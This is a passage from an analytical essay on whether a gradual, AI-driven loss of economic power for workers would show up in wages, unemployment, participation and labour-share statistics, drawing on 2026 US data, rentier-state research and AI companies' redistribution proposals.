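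But an hour of AI time might not be cheap. If it can produce 100 valuable reports, many people will want it and bid up the price of chips and electricity. If the AI costs $500 an hour, the dinner planner could earn up to $50. Trammell similarly argues that if a robot can do a person's job with a kilowatt-hour of electricity, that kilowatt-hour may be worth a lot, so employers might still hire the person.

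In *We Won't be Missed*, the Yale economist Restrepo (2025) models an economy that needs more bottleneck work, such as producing food and energy, to keep growing, but can grow without more supplementary work, such as hospitality and the arts. As computing power expands, machines take on all the bottleneck work, sometimes alongside people, and may leave some of the supplementary work entirely to humans. In both kinds of work, wages can't exceed the cost of the computing needed to do the same job.

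That cap stays roughly constant while output grows with computing power, so the labour share falls towards zero. By Restrepo's figures, a human brain performs perhaps 10^16 to 10^18 operations a second, and the world's computers might one day perform 10^54.

Even so, Restrepo finds that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before AGI. A small number of them could move to a zone without AGI and produce things the old way. In an efficient economy, this move can't increase total output, so their work outside the zone must be worth at least the old wage.

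The proof assumes that computing power and human skill are the only scarce things. If the people in the zone also need land and energy, they have to compete with the AI economy for both, which is Barnett's worry. Restrepo expects AGI to help expand such resources, and he notes that if people own the land, they gain from its rising price. The guarantee is also weaker than it sounds, because he compares wages with those in an economy that has no AI computing. Wages could rise far above that level and then fall most of the way back.

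How the fall would look depends on what limits automation. If the limit is computing power, machines take over tasks gradually and total wages rise smoothly. If the limit is knowing how to automate a task, each breakthrough takes effect at once. Workers who alone can do some essential job earn a premium, which they lose as soon as a machine can do the job.

Restrepo's title refers to what would happen if half of all workers stopped working. Today the economy would collapse, but in his AGI economy they "would not be missed". Borretti fears something similar about strikes, but in Restrepo's model total pay is higher than before AGI. If the model is right, wages would not show that people had lost their leverage.

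### Work that customers want a person to do

Restrepo assumes that with enough computing power, a machine can make up for lacking a human touch. He suggests that few people would deny a sick child a far better doctor because it was a machine. Alex Imas, whose prediction about human-centred jobs Borretti borrowed, thinks people's preference for humans is stronger. In *What will be scarce?*, he calls these jobs the relational sector and argues that spending will move towards them as machines make other things cheap.

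Imas's main evidence is the decline of farm employment. About 40% of American workers were in agriculture in 1900, and fewer than 2% are now. Food became cheap, people could only eat so much, and they spent the savings on other things. Imas cites a study that attributes more than three-quarters of such shifts between industries to rising incomes and about a quarter to changes in relative prices. The spending of rich households also hints at what people buy when they have more money. The top fifth of American households spend about 4.3 times as much as the bottom fifth overall, but the gap is much wider for restaurant meals, entertainment and education.

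Imas also ran experiments on why people value scarce and human-made things. In one, people were willing to pay roughly twice as much for a product after learning that some others, chosen at random, would not be able to have it. In another, people bid for art prints. Being the only copy added 44% to the value of a print made by a human, but only 21% to one made with AI. He concludes that people see anything made with AI as easy to reproduce. The experiments are about objects and exclusivity, so they are weak evidence of how much of their income people would spend on human nurses or teachers. In an interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, Imas said that economists don't have the data to tell which jobs customers would pay extra to keep human.

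Starbucks provides some evidence too. It tried to run its cafes with fewer workers and more automation, decided this was a mistake, and began hiring more baristas per store. Making coffee is easy to automate, so the reversal suggests that customers care about more than the coffee.

Imas thinks the labour share may well shrink, but that demand for human service will keep labour a substantial part of the economy. Trammell doubts even that. In Forethought's *Is labor a luxury in the long run?* (2026), he concedes that a mild taste for human performers could in principle keep the labour share high, since machines can be mass-produced and people can't. If everyone had warehouses full of cars and clothes, almost anyone would prefer a concert ticket to another warehouse.

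But people keep inventing new products to buy. Trammell imagines economists in Mongolia in the year 1000, who might have reasoned that people would eventually have enough horses, cheese and yurts and would spend the rest of their money on singers. Today singers still receive almost none of people's spending, because people can now buy cars and smartphones. Similarly, he notes that Coca-Cola's original drink fell from more than half of American soda sales in 1940 to less than a fifth today, mostly because companies kept inventing alternatives. AI would presumably invent new products faster than people ever have.

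Human services also take up time that the customer could spend on something else. If machine-made entertainment became good enough, people might turn down a play even if it were free.

In a comment on Imas's essay, Trammell argued that the spending of today's rich is a poor guide to how ordinary people will spend when they are richer, because there will be new things to buy by then. The rich have probably spent more than the poor on human performers since the Dark Ages, yet society has become hundreds of times richer and its spending on performers is still close to zero. This seems a strong objection to forecasting from billionaires' habits, but a weaker one to Imas's broader list, because care and education still employ many people, unlike court music.

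Governments could also reserve some jobs for humans. Korinek and Suh call jobs such as judge and priest "nostalgic jobs". In their model, wages can keep growing if there are enough of these jobs, even when machines could do all work. They warn that this may not last, since people might find it hard to defend keeping human judges if machines were clearly fairer.

Imas and Trammell disagree about the labour share more than about wages. Trammell leaves open whether wages will rise or fall, and says they rise in the simplest models. If Imas is right, pay in the relational sector could stay good indefinitely, whether or not its workers had any leverage.

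### When wages would give a warning

Wages are a useful warning sign if machines can do nearly everything people can and a resource that both need, such as land or energy, stays scarce, or if investors stop funding tools that workers use and fund fully automated production instead. Wages are reassuring, perhaps falsely, if some essential tasks still need people, if computing stays expensive, or if customers insist on a human. These conditions fit well with the stage of a hidden decline in which people are still comfortable. Theory therefore supports the wage half of the second premise in some economies, but not in those where a decline would be easiest to hide.

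These results concern average wages, which can rise even when most workers' wages fall. In another version of Korinek and Suh's model, workers differ in the hardest task they can do. A shrinking group at the top earns more and more, while everyone whose hardest task can be automated earns the same as a machine. Suppose 100 workers each earn 100, and then 80 of them drop to 60 while the other 20 rise to 400. The average rises by 28%, but 80% of workers take a 40% pay cut. Those workers would certainly notice, so the argument that decline would show up in wages is stronger in an unequal economy than in one where everyone's pay rises together.

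People might still not notice the decline all at once. Imas told Patel about American telephone operators, whose work machines took over between 1920 and 1940, even though the technology existed at the start. The operators mostly found other jobs, but at lower pay. He thinks gradual change like this could be one of the worst outcomes politically, because a sudden rise in unemployment of two or three percentage points counts as a national emergency, while a gradual move into worse jobs does not.

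## What official statistics would record, and what they show in 2026

Theory doesn't settle whether wages would fall, so the second premise of the visibility argument depends heavily on other figures. The best known is the unemployment rate, but how much it rises depends on what people do after a machine replaces them.

### Twenty lost jobs, counted in different ways

Suppose the imaginary town had 100 adults instead of 1,000, with 60 employed and three looking for work. The unemployment rate would still be 4.8%. Now suppose machines take over the work of 20 people.

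Employment falls from 60 to 40 whether the 20 people who leave their jobs look for new ones or retire. If all 20 look for work, they join the 3 already looking, and the unemployment rate is 23 out of 63, or 36.5%, far above the peak of about 25% in the United States during the Great Depression. If all 20 retire on good terms, the rate is 3 out of 43, or 7.0%, which would be unremarkable in a recession.

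The unemployment rate could also reach 7.0% because people gave up looking for work. American statisticians count people without work as unemployed only if they are available for a job and have looked for one in the past four weeks. Twenty people who badly want jobs but have stopped applying would therefore have the same effect on the rate as 20 happily retired people.

| | All 20 look for work | All 20 retire happily | All 20 give up looking |
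|---|---|---|---|
| People with jobs | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| Participation rate | 63% | 43% | 43% |
| Unemployment rate | 36.5% | 7.0% | 7.0% |
| Unemployment rate, adding everyone who wants a job | 36.5% | 7.0% | 36.5% |

The number of people with jobs is the best guide in the table to how much work machines have taken over, because it falls equally in every column. But it doesn't show whether people were happy to stop working. The wider unemployment rate in the last row roughly does, though it would barely change in a decline where everyone was happy to stop.

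Average pay can also rise without anyone getting a raise, if low-paid workers lose their jobs. Suppose that 20 of the original 60 workers earned $30,000 a year, 25 earned $50,000 and 15 earned $100,000. Average pay was about $56,000, and median pay, which is what the worker in the middle earns, was $50,000. If machines replace the 20 lowest-paid workers, average pay rises to nearly $69,000, while the median stays at $50,000. Statisticians can correct for this by tracking pay for a fixed mix of jobs, but the hourly pay figure in the monthly American jobs report is a plain average.

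The labour share is a more reliable measure because it doesn't depend on whether the 20 are looking for work. The town's wage bill falls from $3.35 million to $2.75 million, so if machines keep its total income at $5 million, the labour share drops from 67% to 55%.

Wealth inequality depends mostly on who owns the machines. It widens if one family owns them, but it might narrow if the town's pension fund does, even while a third of the jobs disappear. Wealth is also harder to measure than pay, because most people don't sell their house or business in a given year, so statisticians have to estimate what it is worth.

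### The jobs report for November 2026

The United States publishes detailed labour figures every month, so early signs of a decline should be easier to find there than in most countries. *US Economy Lost Jobs in November, Unemployment Rate Dropped to 4%* (Rainey, 2026) gives the newest figures. The number of jobs fell by 6,000 in November, when analysts had expected a gain of about 90,000, yet the unemployment rate also fell, from 4.1% to 4.0%.

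Both can happen because the figures come from separate surveys, one of employers and one of households, and each has some random error. The labour force also shrank by about 178,000 that month. As in the town, someone who stops looking for work lowers the unemployment rate without getting a job.

Economists read the same report in opposite ways. Carl Weinberg of High Frequency Economics called it "awesomely strong", arguing that nearly everyone who wants a job has one and employers can't find more people to hire. Heather Long of Navy Federal Credit Union called it "shockingly weak" and described a country stuck in "low hire, low fire", where people with jobs keep them but few firms are hiring.

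Much of the disagreement is about how many new jobs the country now needs. In Xinhua's *U.S. unexpectedly sheds jobs in November* (2026), the economist Dean Baker notes that employers added an average of 47,000 jobs a month over three months. With almost no net immigration, he says, most estimates suggest this is enough to keep unemployment from rising. The labour economist Guy Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, thinks a loss of 6,000 jobs would have set off some panic two or three years ago, but he now considers it ordinary noise in a slowly improving labour market.

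Berger is probably right about the month, but low immigration makes the unemployment rate a less reliable warning of falling demand for workers. Suppose machines replace five people in the town of 100, five other workers move abroad, and the replaced workers take their jobs. Then 55 people are working and three are looking, so the unemployment rate is 5.2%, hardly higher than before. If AI reduced the demand for workers while immigration policy reduced the supply, the unemployment rate could stay near 4% for years.

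Pay looked worse than unemployment in November. Hourly wages were 3.0% higher than a year earlier, but prices had risen by 3.7%, so the average worker had taken a small real pay cut. Households can feel that cut, though mainly as higher prices. Long noted that wage growth was the lowest in more than five years.

### People who have left the labour force

The participation rate, which early retirement would lower, fell to 61.5% in June 2026, the lowest in half a century apart from the Covid pandemic (Gioino, 2026, *Labor force participation falls to 61.5%, the lowest in 50 years*). Gioino attributed the fall more to the supply of workers than to AI, which people had blamed. In September, *Fewer Americans Are Working or Looking for a Job* (Bramwell, 2026) described the fall over six months as among the fastest in nearly eight decades of data and reported that experts disagreed about the cause.

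The St. Louis Fed, in *What's Behind the Sharp Drop in Labor Force Participation?* (2026), attributed most of the fall in participation in the first half of the year to an ageing population and a statistical correction. It also found a sharp drop among prime-age workers (usually defined as those aged 25 to 54), which ageing and early retirement do not easily explain.

Berger explains that each January the Bureau of Labor Statistics, which publishes the US jobs report, adopts new population estimates but doesn't revise the earlier months. Its series can therefore jump from December to January even if no one's circumstances have changed. Several commentators had noticed that the labour force appeared to have shrunk by a million people over the year to November, but it grew by 337,000 in an experimental version of the series that smooths out the jump.

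But the correction can't account for everything. *The Employment Situation* (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026) put participation at 61.6% in August, half a percentage point lower than in January. If January's figure already included the new estimates, the fall after that was real. The percentage of adults with jobs changed little over the same months, so some of the fall probably came from fewer people looking for work rather than fewer having it.

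Since then both figures have edged up. Money Tracker Daily's *Jobs Report* (2026) lists participation at 61.8% in November and the percentage of adults with jobs at 59.3%, up from 59.1% in August. People giving up looking for work therefore doesn't explain the fall in unemployment over the autumn as a whole, although it does explain the fall in November. Berger also puts the percentage of prime-age adults with jobs at 80.7%. If machines were pushing large numbers of people out of work, that percentage would eventually have to fall, but so far it looks healthy.

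Some people have left work in roughly the way Critch imagined. Labour force participation among Americans aged 55 and over fell to 36.9% in July, and Money Talks News' *Fewer Older Americans Are Working. Here's One Likely Reason* (2026) links this partly to stock market gains, though economists cite other reasons as well. AI has helped push share prices up, so it may have removed some older people from the labour force by making them richer, without doing any of their work. A statistician couldn't tell from the participation rate alone whether people had left for this reason or because a machine had replaced them.

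Marketplace's *Why are so many men opting out of the labor force?* (2026) notes that 95% of prime-age men once worked or looked for work. That percentage fell for decades before AI chatbots could have contributed, and a growing number of these men now wonder whether looking for a job is worth the trouble. The participation rate recorded this decline throughout, and it is one of the larger changes in American working life. Anyone who relied on the unemployment rate alone would have missed it, because that rate rose and fell many times over the same decades and is low today.

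The wider unemployment rate from the town example can also be calculated for the United States. In August, 7.0 million Americans were officially unemployed, and another 5.7 million wanted a job but had not looked recently or could not start one. Counting them as unemployed would raise the rate from 4.1% to about 7.2%. The official rate leaves out this large group, but the bureau publishes its size every month, and it changed little in August.

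### The lowest labour share on record

The labour share has changed far more than the jobs figures. It was 66.2% of nonfarm business income at the end of 1960. Phillips (2026), in *U.S. workers' share of national income falls to a new low*, put it at 53.7% in the first quarter of 2026, then the lowest in a series that starts in 1947. In the second quarter it fell to 52.8% (Bureau of Labor Statistics, 2026, *Labor share at its lowest level, 52.8 percent, in second quarter 2026*).

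By a broader measure that covers the whole economy, including government and housing, pay and benefits came to 49.6% of national income in the third quarter. Main Street Independent's *Workers' share of US income falls to 49.6% in third quarter* (2026) reports that 2026 is on course to be the only year since 1929 in which workers received less than half.

The narrower share, which is the labour cost of a unit of output divided by its price, probably fell in the third quarter too. Times of Oman's *US labour productivity rises 3.6% in Q3 2026* (2026) reports a first estimate that labour costs per unit fell by 0.7%, because output per hour rose faster than hourly pay. Unless firms also cut their prices, workers received a smaller share of the value of what those firms sold.

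The labour share, one of the figures that the visibility argument relies on, has reached a record low, while unemployment is close to 4%. The timing of the fall doesn't fit very well with AI being the cause. *A new low for American workers* (Crosby, 2026) gives a labour share of 63.9% for early 2000. Since 2010 it has mostly been between 54% and 57%. Most of the 11-point fall since 2000 therefore happened before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022.

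Gregory Daco, chief economist at the consultancy EY-Parthenon, thinks AI has little to do with the recent part either. *Workers' share of America's income is at a record low* (Roytburg, 2026) reports his account of the second quarter, in which output grew by 1.7% while hours worked grew by only 0.3%. Compensation grew by 2.6%, which was flat or slightly down after inflation, and profit margins reached a record. Daco credits the productivity gains to a decade of ordinary automation and investment, and to firms hiring less after overhiring when the pandemic ended. He says AI has so far mostly concentrated profits in fewer companies.

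Daco doesn't find this reassuring, because he sees no reason for the labour share to stop falling at 50%. In the 1990s a few companies also captured the first gains from computing, but cheaper software then spread through the economy and wages rose. Roytburg notes that nothing guarantees the same will happen with AI.

Crosby mentions other possible explanations, such as globalisation, weaker unions and the growth of gig work. The law also plays a part. In May 2025 the Trump administration stopped enforcing a rule that made it harder for firms to treat employees as independent contractors, and it later proposed to repeal the rule. An employee can cost a business up to 30% more than a contractor, so a firm can pay less for the same work by changing the contract.

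An investment boom can have little direct effect on gross domestic product, the most widely quoted measure of the economy, when companies import the equipment they buy. When a company imports a server, accountants add its price to investment and subtract the same amount as an import, so the purchase itself adds nothing to GDP. By the summer of 2026, American net imports of large computers, mainly servers for AI, had reached $450 billion a year, compared with about $50 billion a year up to 2023.

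### Young workers in exposed jobs

The best evidence that AI has already affected employment concerns people at the start of their careers. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2025), in *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, used records from the payroll company ADP that cover millions of American workers. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work AI could do or speed up, then compared employment among people of the same age in more and less exposed occupations.

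Their latest version, from August 2026, has data up to June. They found no sign that AI had displaced workers across the whole economy. But among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the occupations most exposed to AI was 19% lower than if it had kept pace with employment in less exposed ones. A year earlier the gap was 15%. Experienced workers had no comparable gap.

The 19% measures how far young workers' employment in the exposed occupations has fallen behind their employment in other occupations, not the share of them who lost their jobs. In *No Widespread Displacement, but the AI Employment Gap for Young Workers*, their summary of the revision, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) explain that employment fell by about 11% in the exposed occupations and grew by about 10% in the others. If both groups had started at 100, they would now be at 89 and 110, and 89 is 19% below 110. Their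 total would be 199, down from 200.

The gap could therefore open even if nearly every young person still found a job. Someone who would have become a junior programmer but manages a shop instead widens the gap twice, because she makes one group smaller and the other larger. She may well be worse off even though she has a job.

Most of the change came from firms hiring fewer young people, not from firing them, and base pay stayed almost the same. The declines were concentrated in jobs where people mostly use AI to do a task for them. In jobs where AI mostly helps the worker, employment was flat or rising, especially among experienced people. Young workers also did worse in jobs that rely on knowledge from textbooks and written procedures, while experienced workers gained in jobs that rely on knowledge from practice.

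A freeze on junior hiring would be harder to see in official statistics than the layoffs and pay cuts that supporters of the visibility argument tend to picture. When a firm stops hiring juniors, nobody is dismissed, and the people who would have had the jobs never find out. Berger (2026), in *High Frequency Labor Market Indicators (9/24)*, reported that new claims for unemployment insurance had been below 200,000 for two weeks running, a sign of very few layoffs. But a graduate who has never worked usually can't claim, so a hiring freeze could last for years with hardly any effect on that number. The freeze could even raise average pay, since beginners earn less than other workers.

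### Graduates in the summer of 2026

If firms have stopped hiring beginners, new graduates should be struggling to find work. *The Early Impacts of AI on Employment among Recent College Graduates* (Fairlie and Wu, 2026) looked for this in the Current Population Survey, the household survey behind the official unemployment rate. It studied people aged 22 to 25 who had a bachelor's degree and were not enrolled in school, and focused on June, July and August, when new graduates enter the labour market. This group's unemployment rate is usually almost two percentage points higher in those months than in the rest of the year, so comparing summer with spring would wrongly suggest a worsening job market every year.

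Fairlie and Wu compared the summer of 2026 with the four previous summers. They also used difference-in-differences, which compares the change in one group with the change in another. For example, if unemployment rises from 7% to 9% among recent graduates and from 2% to 3% among older graduates, the rise among recent graduates is one percentage point larger, and that extra point needs explaining. They compared recent graduates both with older graduates and with young people who hadn't been to college.

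They found no spike, and no significant rise relative to either group. They then added the "sidelined unemployed", graduates who say they want a job but aren't looking. Counting them raised the measured unemployment rate by nearly two points, but the rate still didn't increase significantly in 2026. On this evidence, graduates giving up their job search doesn't explain why the official rate showed no significant rise.

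Brynjolfsson and colleagues counted jobs in particular occupations, whereas Fairlie and Wu counted graduates without any job, so both results could be right if graduates moved into less exposed work. Some graduates might also have gone on to further study, which would take them out of Fairlie and Wu's sample. And "no significant increase" doesn't rule out a small rise in unemployment among recent graduates, because the survey reaches relatively few of them.

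Other researchers are also divided. Fairlie and Wu list four studies that found sizeable effects on employment, hiring or unemployment claims in exposed occupations, and four that found little effect or pointed to another explanation. They suspect that the studies disagree partly because firms had barely begun to use AI during the periods covered.

### Why it is hard to blame or clear AI

Researchers estimate AI's effect on employment by comparing jobs that AI can affect with jobs it can't, since they can't keep AI out of half the country and compare the halves. But the two groups differ in other ways. Exposed jobs often require a degree and can often be done from home. Employers in these fields may also have hired too many people when borrowing was cheap, then stopped hiring when interest rates rose.

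Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested several of these explanations. The gap remained when they left out technology firms and computer jobs, and when they allowed for remote work and interest rates. It also kept growing long after interest rates peaked. By November 2022 exposed young workers were roughly back to their pre-pandemic position, so the later decline wasn't simply the end of a hiring boom.

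However, the gap shrank after adjusting for education, and it was smaller in national surveys than in the ADP data. Some of the occupations had also started to diverge before generative AI was widely used. The paper presents its results as an early warning rather than an estimate of what AI caused, which seems right. AI fits the pattern better than any single alternative explanation, but several alternatives together could account for a good part of it.

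In 2026, Fairlie and Wu found some evidence of higher unemployment in occupations where people can work remotely. AI might be the reason, because it can often do work that people can do entirely on a laptop. Another possible reason is that firms are reluctant to train beginners they never meet.

A more basic limit of comparisons between occupations is that they can detect an effect only if it hits some jobs harder than others. If AI lowered demand for every kind of worker equally, exposed and unexposed jobs would decline together and the comparison would show no effect. The hidden-decline stories are about an economy-wide loss, but the most careful method available is best at finding losses concentrated in particular occupations.

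Asking employers doesn't settle whether AI is behind job cuts. An executive may prefer to tell shareholders that the company is automating rather than that sales are poor, while another may keep quiet about automation for fear of a backlash. The investor Marc Andreessen, whom Fairlie and Wu quote, considers AI a convenient scapegoat for firms that wanted to cut staff anyway, and says that until December 2025 it couldn't do the jobs in question. Even if he was right about the technology then, his claim is a poor guide to late 2026, when AI agents often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more.

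### What people could notice

CBS News' *This number helps explain why many Americans are down on the economy* (2026) brought the record-low labour share to a general audience in June, and other outlets covered it again when it fell further. Crosby cites a Pew survey from July in which 76% of Americans rated the economy as poor or only fair, despite low unemployment and some growth. She suggests that the falling labour share may be one reason.

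The gloom may reflect a change in labour's share of income, but inflation explains it at least as well. When pay rises by 3.0% and prices by 3.7%, people can tell that their wages buy less without looking at the national accounts. Daco blames oil for much of the inflation in the spring and summer, so workers have good reason to be annoyed about petrol prices and little reason to suspect that the division of income between labour and capital has changed. The gloom shows that people notice when their pay falls behind prices, but it doesn't show that they notice changes in the labour share.

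The events of 2026 are therefore a limited test of the third premise, which requires people both to notice a change and to connect it to AI. If Daco is right, AI did little to lower the labour share, and people were right not to blame it. But an AI-driven fall might look much the same at first. The labour share has been falling since 2000, and anyone who blamed AI for a further fall would have to argue with people who blamed trade, weak unions or the aftermath of the pandemic. The unemployment rate could stay low in the meantime.

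A large effect would be easier to identify in official statistics. Ageing and immigration can't explain a steep fall in the percentage of prime-age adults with jobs, and a doubling in the number of people who want work and can't find it would be difficult to hide. On the evidence so far, official figures would probably reveal a rapid collapse within a few months. They are much less useful for recognising the first few years of a slow one, when graduates take worse jobs than they expected and their employers' profits rise.

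Wage and employment figures would reliably show a decline only if they remained trustworthy. Berger warned in September that the risk of political tampering with American statistical agencies was growing. Ordinary disruption can also damage the figures. The household survey has no unemployment rate for October 2025 because nobody collected the data during the federal government shutdown.

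## Redistribution: if public payments replace wages

Even accurate figures on pay and jobs will alarm fewer people if the government replaces their lost income. A family whose income holds steady has little reason to follow the labour share or protest its decline. Statisticians would still record the fall in wages, so public payments mainly cast doubt on the fourth premise of the visibility argument, that people would demand a remedy.

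### How large the payments would have to be

Suppose an economy produces 100 and workers receive 55 of it in wages. Automation then multiplies output by ten, but the labour share falls to 5%, so total wages fall to 50. If households own no shares, a public payment of 5, or 0.5% of the new output, restores their old income. A payment of 10% of output raises their income to 150, nearly triple what it was before automation.

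| | Before | After, no payment | After, payment of 0.5% | After, payment of 10% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | 100 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Wages | 55 | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Public payment | 0 | 0 | 5 | 100 |
| Household income | 55 | 50 | 55 | 150 |
| Households' share of output | 55% | 5% | 5.5% | 15% |
| Part of household income paid by the state | 0% | 0% | 9% | 67% |

In the last column, people are richer than they have ever been. But they receive only 15% of output, and two-thirds of their income depends on what the government decides.

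The 0.5% payment looks cheap because it replaces only the loss in total wages. Suppose 100 workers used to earn 0.55 each, and now ten specialists share all the wages while the other 90 earn nothing. Giving those 90 their old pay costs 49.5, or about 5% of output. The United States spends roughly that share of its output on Social Security, its public pension system.

Automation also changes the government's income. If the government taxes wages at 30% and profits at 20%, it collects 16.5 from wages and 9 from profits before automation, so 65% of its revenue comes from wages. Afterwards it collects 15 from wages and 190 from profits, so wages supply only 7%, even though tax law is unchanged. Total revenue is eight times larger but has fallen from 25.5% of output to 20.5%. Anthropic (2026) argues in its *Economic Policy Framework* that because the United States taxes labour more heavily than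 capital, a falling labour share would reduce government revenue as a share of the economy just as more people needed support.

### Why a government might stop listening

Kulveit and colleagues worry more about how the shift affects politics. Rulers who needed their citizens had a reason to build schools and extend political rights. A government that lives on taxes from AI companies loses little when its citizens are idle or uncooperative, so it can ignore them or take away their liberties with less harm to itself.

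Redistribution could further weaken people's position. If the economy stops serving them, they can ask the state to share out the proceeds, but they would then depend on the state continuing to act in their interests. They would also lose what economic leverage they had over the government, which would gain leverage over them.

*The Intelligence Curse* (Drago and Laine, 2025) applies similar reasoning to public spending. A state that taxes workers gets some money back when it educates them, and it loses that return if it taxes AI instead. Drago and Laine answer the objection that parents will always want human teachers by saying that somebody still has to fund the school. They also expect competition between countries to keep payments low, because a state that taxed its AI companies to pay everyone a basic income might fall behind states that didn't.

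In the paper's default outcome, governments cut public spending and most people can't support themselves, which would be obvious to everyone. In the milder outcome, relative disempowerment, the state might look efficient and even benevolent. The argument that decline would be visible is therefore harder to defend if governments are generous than if they cut spending.

Drago and Laine suggest watching the share of government revenue that comes from AI companies. Corporate taxes made up 11.5% of government revenue in the average rich country in 2022, whereas oil supplies about 30% of Norway's state revenue and about 75% of Saudi Arabia's. Drago and Laine would take a similar reliance on AI companies as a sign that the decline they predict had begun. Finance ministries could publish this share every year, though few households would feel it change.

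The argument leaves out a government's dependence on the companies whose AI profits fund it. Unlike an oil deposit, an AI company can hire lobbyists and threaten to move abroad. So a government might become less attentive to voters without becoming independent, because it would be responding to its largest taxpayers instead.

### What oil money has done to governments

Countries that depend on oil revenue are the closest thing to a test, because their governments can raise money without much work from their citizens. Political scientists call them rentier states, after "rent" in the sense of income from owning a resource.

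In *Does Oil Hinder Democracy?* (2001), the political scientist Michael Ross compared 113 countries between 1971 and 1997. Countries that exported more oil tended to be more authoritarian, including outside the Middle East. He found some evidence that their governments used low taxes and favours to dampen demands for democracy, and that they spent more on security forces.

But comparisons between countries can mislead. Saudi Arabia was a monarchy before anyone found oil there, so oil can't simply explain its lack of national elections. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo tried to avoid this problem in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) by tracking whether each country became less democratic over a long period as it relied more on oil and minerals. They found no such effect. In many of their tests, greater reliance on resources was associated with more democracy.

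Jørgen Andersen and Ross replied in *The Big Oil Change* (2014) that the long period hid a turning point. Until the 1970s, foreign companies kept much of the profit from oil in developing countries. Then governments took control of it. From about 1980, oil-rich dictatorships were less likely than others to become democracies. If they are right, oil does political harm when the money reaches the government. This complicates proposals to tax AI companies and pay households, because the tax that funds the payments also makes the government dependent on AI revenue.

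Kevin Tsui's *More Oil, Less Democracy* (2011) reaches a similar conclusion using the timing and size of oil discoveries, which governments can't easily choose. A discovery of 100 billion barrels, about as much as Iraq originally had, left a country's democracy score almost 20 percentage points below its trend after thirty years.

Much of this research is about why dictatorships last, but a large share of AI profit will arise in countries that already hold free elections. Tania Masi and Roberto Ricciuti (2019) compared countries that discovered oil with weighted combinations of similar countries that didn't. Most of the countries that discovered oil became less democratic, but those that were already fairly democratic did not.

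Norway is the usual example. Its oil fund is worth more than $1.7 trillion, or over $300,000 for each Norwegian, and Norwegians still vote governments out. The economist Steinar Holden, who advised its finance ministry, points out that before Norway found oil, it had been a stable democracy since 1905, with a capable civil service, little corruption and an attentive press. The fund's money goes into the public budget rather than directly to citizens, who also pay substantial taxes on their earnings. Norway is good evidence that strong institutions can survive a windfall, but its governments have always relied on Norwegian workers.

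Experiments have tested one part of the argument, that people watch a government more closely when it spends their taxes. In Indonesia, Laura Paler (2013) led some citizens to think of their local government's budget as tax money and others to think of it as a windfall. The first group was more willing to monitor officials. But Brandon de la Cuesta and colleagues (2019) found in Ghana and Uganda that people demanded as much accountability for oil money and foreign aid as for taxes. So people who pay no tax may well still care how the government behaves. Neither experiment tested whether a government that doesn't need their taxes would care what they think.

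### Comfortable citizens in the Gulf

Oil income alone doesn't determine how much a government does for its people. The political scientists Ferdinand Eibl and Steffen Hertog compare Oman with Equatorial Guinea. Both had resource income of slightly more than $8,000 a person between 1995 and 2014, and a single autocrat had ruled each country since the 1970s. In Oman, deaths among children fell from 159 per 1,000 births in 1971 to 9 in 2010. In Equatorial Guinea, infant deaths fell only from 263 to 109, while the president's circle kept most of the money.

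Eibl and Hertog argue that autocrats share oil wealth when they fear the population might otherwise overthrow them. Oman's sultan came to power during a rebellion, so he had good reason to spend money on his people. Drago and Laine doubt that the threat of overthrow would still protect people under advanced AI, for much the same reasons as Borretti. They also warn that a ruler who buys people off can go back to repression later.

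Kuwait shows how people can lose political influence without losing income. Kuwaiti citizens have free health care, and most employed citizens work for the state. Until May 2024, they also elected a parliament that could question ministers and block laws. The emir then dissolved it and suspended parts of the constitution for up to four years. Citizens' pay and benefits continued, and no mass protests followed.

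The emir announced this on television, and knowing about it didn't get Kuwaitis their parliament back. Comfort isn't the only explanation for the calm, since many Kuwaitis were also tired of years of deadlock between parliament and the cabinet, and criticising the emir is a crime. But someone watching wages for a warning would have seen nothing unusual.

### What OpenAI and Anthropic proposed

The largest AI companies have suggested public payments, mostly as options to study. Anthropic's *Preparing for AI's economic impact* (October 2025) presented nine kinds of policy, many of them from outside economists. Its ideas for a fast and disruptive transition included sovereign wealth funds (government-owned investment funds) with stakes in AI. For a milder transition, they included taxes on computing power or on tokens, the small pieces of text that AI models produce.

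The economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood think a tax on tokens sold to users might work while people are the main customers, but if AI systems come to consume much of the economy's output, a tax on hardware might be the only way left to capture some of the gains. Anthropic wrote that such taxes deserved serious study even though they would reduce its profits, but it did not adopt the nine ideas as its policy.

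Anthropic's June 2026 framework groups its proposals into tiers by unemployment rate. At about 5%, it recommends investment accounts for all Americans. At about 10%, it recommends longer unemployment benefits and monthly payments to people whose benefits have run out. Basic income and AI wealth funds appear only in the last tier, for unemployment above any historical peak, where Anthropic says it isn't yet ready to advocate specific policies.

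The unemployment rate is a risky trigger. In the town of 100 adults where machines took over the work of 20, the rate reached only 7% if those people retired or stopped looking for work, so the town would never qualify even for the second tier. Anthropic recognises part of the problem and tells governments to also watch participation, wages and the labour share. But a programme that waits for an unemployment crisis would arrive late in the slow declines that are hardest to see.

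In April 2026, OpenAI published proposals that include taxes on automated labour, a national wealth fund that AI companies would help finance, and trials of a 32-hour week (The Next Web, 2026). According to The Decoder, the fund would pay proceeds from AI growth directly to citizens, and workers on the shorter week would keep their full pay.

A shorter work week could make a decline harder to see. In the town, the 40 people who still have jobs work a total of 1,600 hours a week if each works 40 hours. At 32 hours each, the same work employs 50 people. If everyone without a job is looking for one, unemployment is then about 21% instead of 36.5%. Ten more households have a wage, which is the policy's aim, but the employment figures understate how much work machines have taken over.

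### What became of the proposals

OpenAI called its ideas "intentionally early and exploratory". Its *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026) records that by June the company had received more than 400 responses and was choosing recipients for research grants of up to $100,000. In July, The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026) reported early talks on public ownership of part of the company.

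Universal Asset Owners' *The State Buys In* values that stake at about $42.6 billion and reports no sign that other AI companies had agreed to do the same. Divided among roughly 340 million Americans, the stake would provide a one-time payment of about $125 each. Distributing 10% of American output would provide about $9,000 per person every year.

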